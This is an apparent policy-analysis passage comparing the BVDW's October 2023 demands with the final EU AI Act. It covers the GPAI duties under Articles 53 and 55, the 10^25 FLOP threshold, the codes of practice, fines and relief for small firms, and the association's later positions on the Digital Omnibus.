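The EU institutions met two of the BVDW's demands of October 2023 by agreeing on the law before the European election and providing for later evaluations. The final law partly met the other two, a fair distribution of duties along the value chain and relief for small companies. This assessment is based on a comparison of the joint appeal with the law and is not the BVDW's own. Web searches turned up no BVDW reaction to the deal, and its papers of 2025 and 2026 deal mainly with supervision, deadlines and labelling.

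### The deal of 8 December 2023

The last trilogue began on 6 December and ended late on 8 December. Breton (2023), the EU's internal market commissioner, put its length at 37 hours in *Statement by Commissioner Breton*. The negotiators replaced the term "foundation model" with the Commission's new term, "general-purpose AI (GPAI) model".

Under the deal the European Parliament announced, every developer of a foundation model would have to draw up technical documentation, comply with EU copyright law and publish a detailed summary of the training content. Developers of models with "systemic risk" would have further duties, such as testing their models for dangerous behaviour and reporting serious incidents. The German, French and Italian governments had opposed both detailed legal duties for models and a division into tiers, and the deal contained both. Parliament also conceded a lot, because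 the duties for models without systemic risk were much lighter than those in its proposed Article 28b.

Bitkom (2023) complained that the deal regulated GPAI models as a technology and left only a small part of the requirements to codes of practice. The German AI Association (KI Bundesverband) welcomed the agreement in its *EU AI Act* (2023), but said that widespread industrial use required a fair distribution of the burden along the value chain. The BVDW had asked for something very similar in October.

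### What model developers have to do

The final articles are in the European Parliament and Council's *Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2024). Article 53 sets out four main duties for every provider of a GPAI model:

- Keep technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation, and give it to the authorities on request.
- Give information to companies that want to build the model into their own AI systems, so that they understand its capabilities and limits and can meet their own obligations.
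- Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- Publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

Article 53 mostly requires providers to describe their models to others. For ordinary models, the final law drops Article 28b's duties to reduce risks before release, tackle bias in the training data and register the model. Providers of open-source models are also exempt from the first two duties in Article 53 unless the model poses a systemic risk.

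Article 51 classifies a model as posing a systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has these if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication). A common rule of thumb for estimating this figure for a language model is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. By this estimate, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is below the threshold, while training one with 400 billion parameters on the same data takes 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is above it. The provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold or change the threshold.

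Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity. Hardly any BVDW member is likely to train such a model.

The rules for companies that adapt a model matter more to the association. Parliament's text had left it unclear whether an agency that tuned a model on a client's past campaigns would take on a developer's duties. Under a recital of the final law, a company that modifies a model has duties only for the modification. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 state that such a company should normally count as a GPAI provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. Tuning the 70-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens of advertising copy would take less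 than a millionth of the original training computation. These limits are a real relief for agencies, although the BVDW's October appeal did not mention the problem.

### Codes of practice under binding duties

The final law keeps the three governments' idea of codes, but the law itself sets the duties, and a code written under Article 56 describes how a provider can fulfil them. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises GPAI models, organises the drafting with developers, downstream companies, independent experts and others. A provider that follows the code can rely on it to show compliance until harmonised technical standards exist. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

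Under the non-paper, a developer that left the code would have escaped most of the detailed rules, though it would still have had to publish a model card. The final law keeps such a developer's duties the same and changes only how it proves compliance. The Commission can fine a provider that breaches its duties up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The final rules also kept a little of the non-paper's observation period. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could impose these fines only from a year later. Unlike the period the governments proposed, this one ended on a fixed date, and the EU did not first have to find repeated breaches.

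The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline. It includes a standard form for documenting a model, similar to the model card in the non-paper. Signatories also agree to answer necessary requests for further information from downstream companies, normally within 14 days. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed the code, while Meta refused, so some of the large companies active in the BVDW took different positions on it.

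### The October demands against the law

The appeal reported by Berlinboxx was short and general, so any rating depends partly on interpretation. The second row of the table is the most debatable because the appeal contained no definition of "fair".

| Demand of October 2023 | Final law | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement before the European election | Deal in December 2023, final adoption on 21 May 2024, election from 6 to 9 June | Met |
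| No one-sided burden on downstream companies | Binding duties for all GPAI providers (Article 53) and cooperation along the value chain (Article 25), but high-risk duties stay with the company that provides the application | Partly met |
| Innovation without much bureaucracy for small firms, with fundamental rights protected | Simpler forms, easier access to test environments and lower maximum fines, but the same basic high-risk requirements | Partly met |
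| Evaluation after the agreement | Regular reviews under Article 112 | Met |

The second demand was only partly met, as the example of the 30-employee agency that builds a job-advertising tool on a licensed model shows. The final list of high-risk uses expressly includes placing targeted job advertisements, so the BVDW's 2021 warning proved correct. The law exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, but never those that profile people, as a tool that selects an audience from personal data usually does. The agency therefore has the full duties of a high-risk provider.

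The law requires the developer to give the agency at least some information about the model, including its intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture, and the origin and preparation of its training data. But developers have to record their methods for detecting bias only in separate documentation for the authorities. The agency could argue that the developer must share these methods with it too, because it needs them to understand the model's limits and meet its own obligations. The developer could reply that its methods are a trade secret, which the law also protects. This gap in the required information is serious for an agency whose tool shows nursing jobs mostly to women.

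Article 25 helps somewhat by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the provider needs. This gives the agency a legal basis for asking but little bargaining power, because the negotiators dropped Parliament's article against unfair contract terms and the AI Office may only recommend voluntary model contract terms. Article 25 also covers a company that turns a general system, such as a chatbot, into a high-risk one. That company becomes the provider, and the original provider must cooperate unless it has clearly ruled out such a change, which it can do with a sentence in its terms.

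The final law gives small firms substantial relief, at least on fines. For most breaches of the high-risk rules, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover. Large companies face the higher of the two and small and medium-sized ones the lower, so an agency with a turnover of €4 million would risk at most €120,000. The law also provides for a simplified technical documentation form for small firms and priority access to regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test a system under an authority's supervision. But small firms must still meet the basic high-risk requirements. As adopted in 2024, the law allowed a simplified quality management system only for companies with fewer than ten employees.

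Article 112 requires the Commission to review the lists of banned and high-risk uses every year and to report on the whole law by August 2029, then every four years. The BVDW's appeal set no date for a review, though five years is a long wait for a technology that it thought was developing too fast for lawmakers to keep up. The Commission proposed the first changes to the law sooner, in November 2025.

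### No public reaction, then a paper on supervision

The searches found no BVDW comment on the deal, Germany's hesitation in January 2024 or the final votes. They did not cover the trade press thoroughly, so they could easily have missed a short statement by Freytag.

January would have been an obvious time for the BVDW to speak, because the deal it had urged was again in doubt. France and Germany wanted to revisit the question of general-purpose AI, and the FDP, a party in the German coalition, wanted lighter requirements. On 30 January the digital minister, Volker Wissing of the FDP, announced that Germany would support the text and said he had achieved improvements for small and medium-sized companies, according to Mangin in *Artificial intelligence*. Four days earlier, the KI Bundesverband (2024) had warned that a failure of the law could do more damage than its flaws. The October appeal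 implied much the same view, but this isn't evidence that the BVDW repeated it in January.

The member states approved the text unanimously on 2 February, according to the German economics ministry (BMWK, 2024). Parliament approved it on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, Table.Media reported.

The BVDW's nearest known activity came a month later, on 12 April, when it sent the economics ministry a three-page paper. The Lobbyregister's *Etablierung einer praxinahen behördlichen Aufsichtsstruktur für den EU AI Act* (2024) lists the paper under the aim of a practical supervisory structure for applying the law in Germany. The BVDW registered this aim on 23 May, two days after the Council's final vote. It had evidently moved on to how the authorities would apply the law.

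### What the BVDW asked for once the law existed

The BVDW pursued the same interest in its papers on the German implementing law. In its *Stellungnahme zur nationalen Durchführung der KI-Verordnung (KI-VO)* (2025), it worried that too many authorities would share supervision and that small firms would suffer from unclear responsibilities and extra reporting. It wanted a coordination centre at the Federal Network Agency to make binding decisions. It repeated this in its *Position zur nationalen Durchführung der KI-Verordnung (KI-VO)* (2026), arguing that different authorities might otherwise judge the same case differently. Neither paper discusses the duties of GPAI providers.

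The BVDW used the Digital Omnibus, the Commission's 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act, mainly to ask for more time. In its *Stellungnahme zum Vorschlag der Europäischen Kommission für eine digitale Omnibus-Verordnung über KI* (2026), the association welcomed a delay of the high-risk duties but wanted them to start at least six months after the relevant technical standards were available. It objected to final deadlines of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 that would apply even without standards. It also supported dropping the registration requirement for systems that are on the high-risk list but qualify for an exemption, and moving responsibility for AI training from companies to public authorities.

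On the labelling of AI-generated content, the BVDW complained that the Commission had offered extra time to providers of generative AI but not to the companies that use it. It argued that these companies needed more time because they had to make technical changes along entire value chains. In 2023 it had referred to the value chain to argue that others besides downstream companies should also have duties. It also warned that too many labels would confuse consumers.

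The BVDW came closest to the GPAI chapter when it discussed supervision. One headline demand in its *Kurzpapier zum Vorschlag der Europäischen Kommission für einen Digital Omnibus* (2025) was that the AI Office's supervision of GPAI model providers should be legally certain and practical. But the details concerned AI *systems* built on such models and AI in very large online platforms. The BVDW feared undefined procedures, undefined fees and costly pre-market assessments, and asked for a risk-based approach. In a March 2026 paper, it added that the AI Office's powers should be clearly separated from those of national authorities. It did not ask in either paper for changes to Articles 53 or 55 or for better information from model developers.

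This does not show that the BVDW was satisfied with the GPAI rules. It was responding to a proposal that left the core duties of model developers unchanged, and lobbyists usually concentrate on what is open for negotiation. Still, if its members had urgently needed information from developers, the BVDW could have said so, as it did raise other points that the Commission had not proposed, such as a duty for authorities to consider innovation.

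One later demand favoured developers. Negotiators wanted to ban AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent or depict child sexual abuse. In BVDW and eco's *Jetzt handeln, um KI-Anwendung in Deutschland zu stärken!* (2026), a letter of 23 April to the German chancellor and digital minister, the two associations supported the ban but wanted a definition narrow enough that makers of AI models would not be liable for misuse by others. This is compatible with the October appeal, since a developer can owe its customers information without being responsible for everything they do, but it moves some responsibility back towards the people who use a model. eco's influence on the wording is unknown.

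### Where the rules stand in late 2026

The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties to the two dates the BVDW had criticised, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The BVDW got the delay, but no guarantee that standards would come before the duties.

Developers of GPAI models got no such delay. Their duties already apply, although they have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models on the market before 2 August 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties by demanding information, evaluating models, restricting their sale and imposing fines.

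The order of the deadlines helps the job-advertising agency, because it can already ask the developer of a newer model for the information Article 53 requires, while its own high-risk duties do not begin until 2 December 2027.
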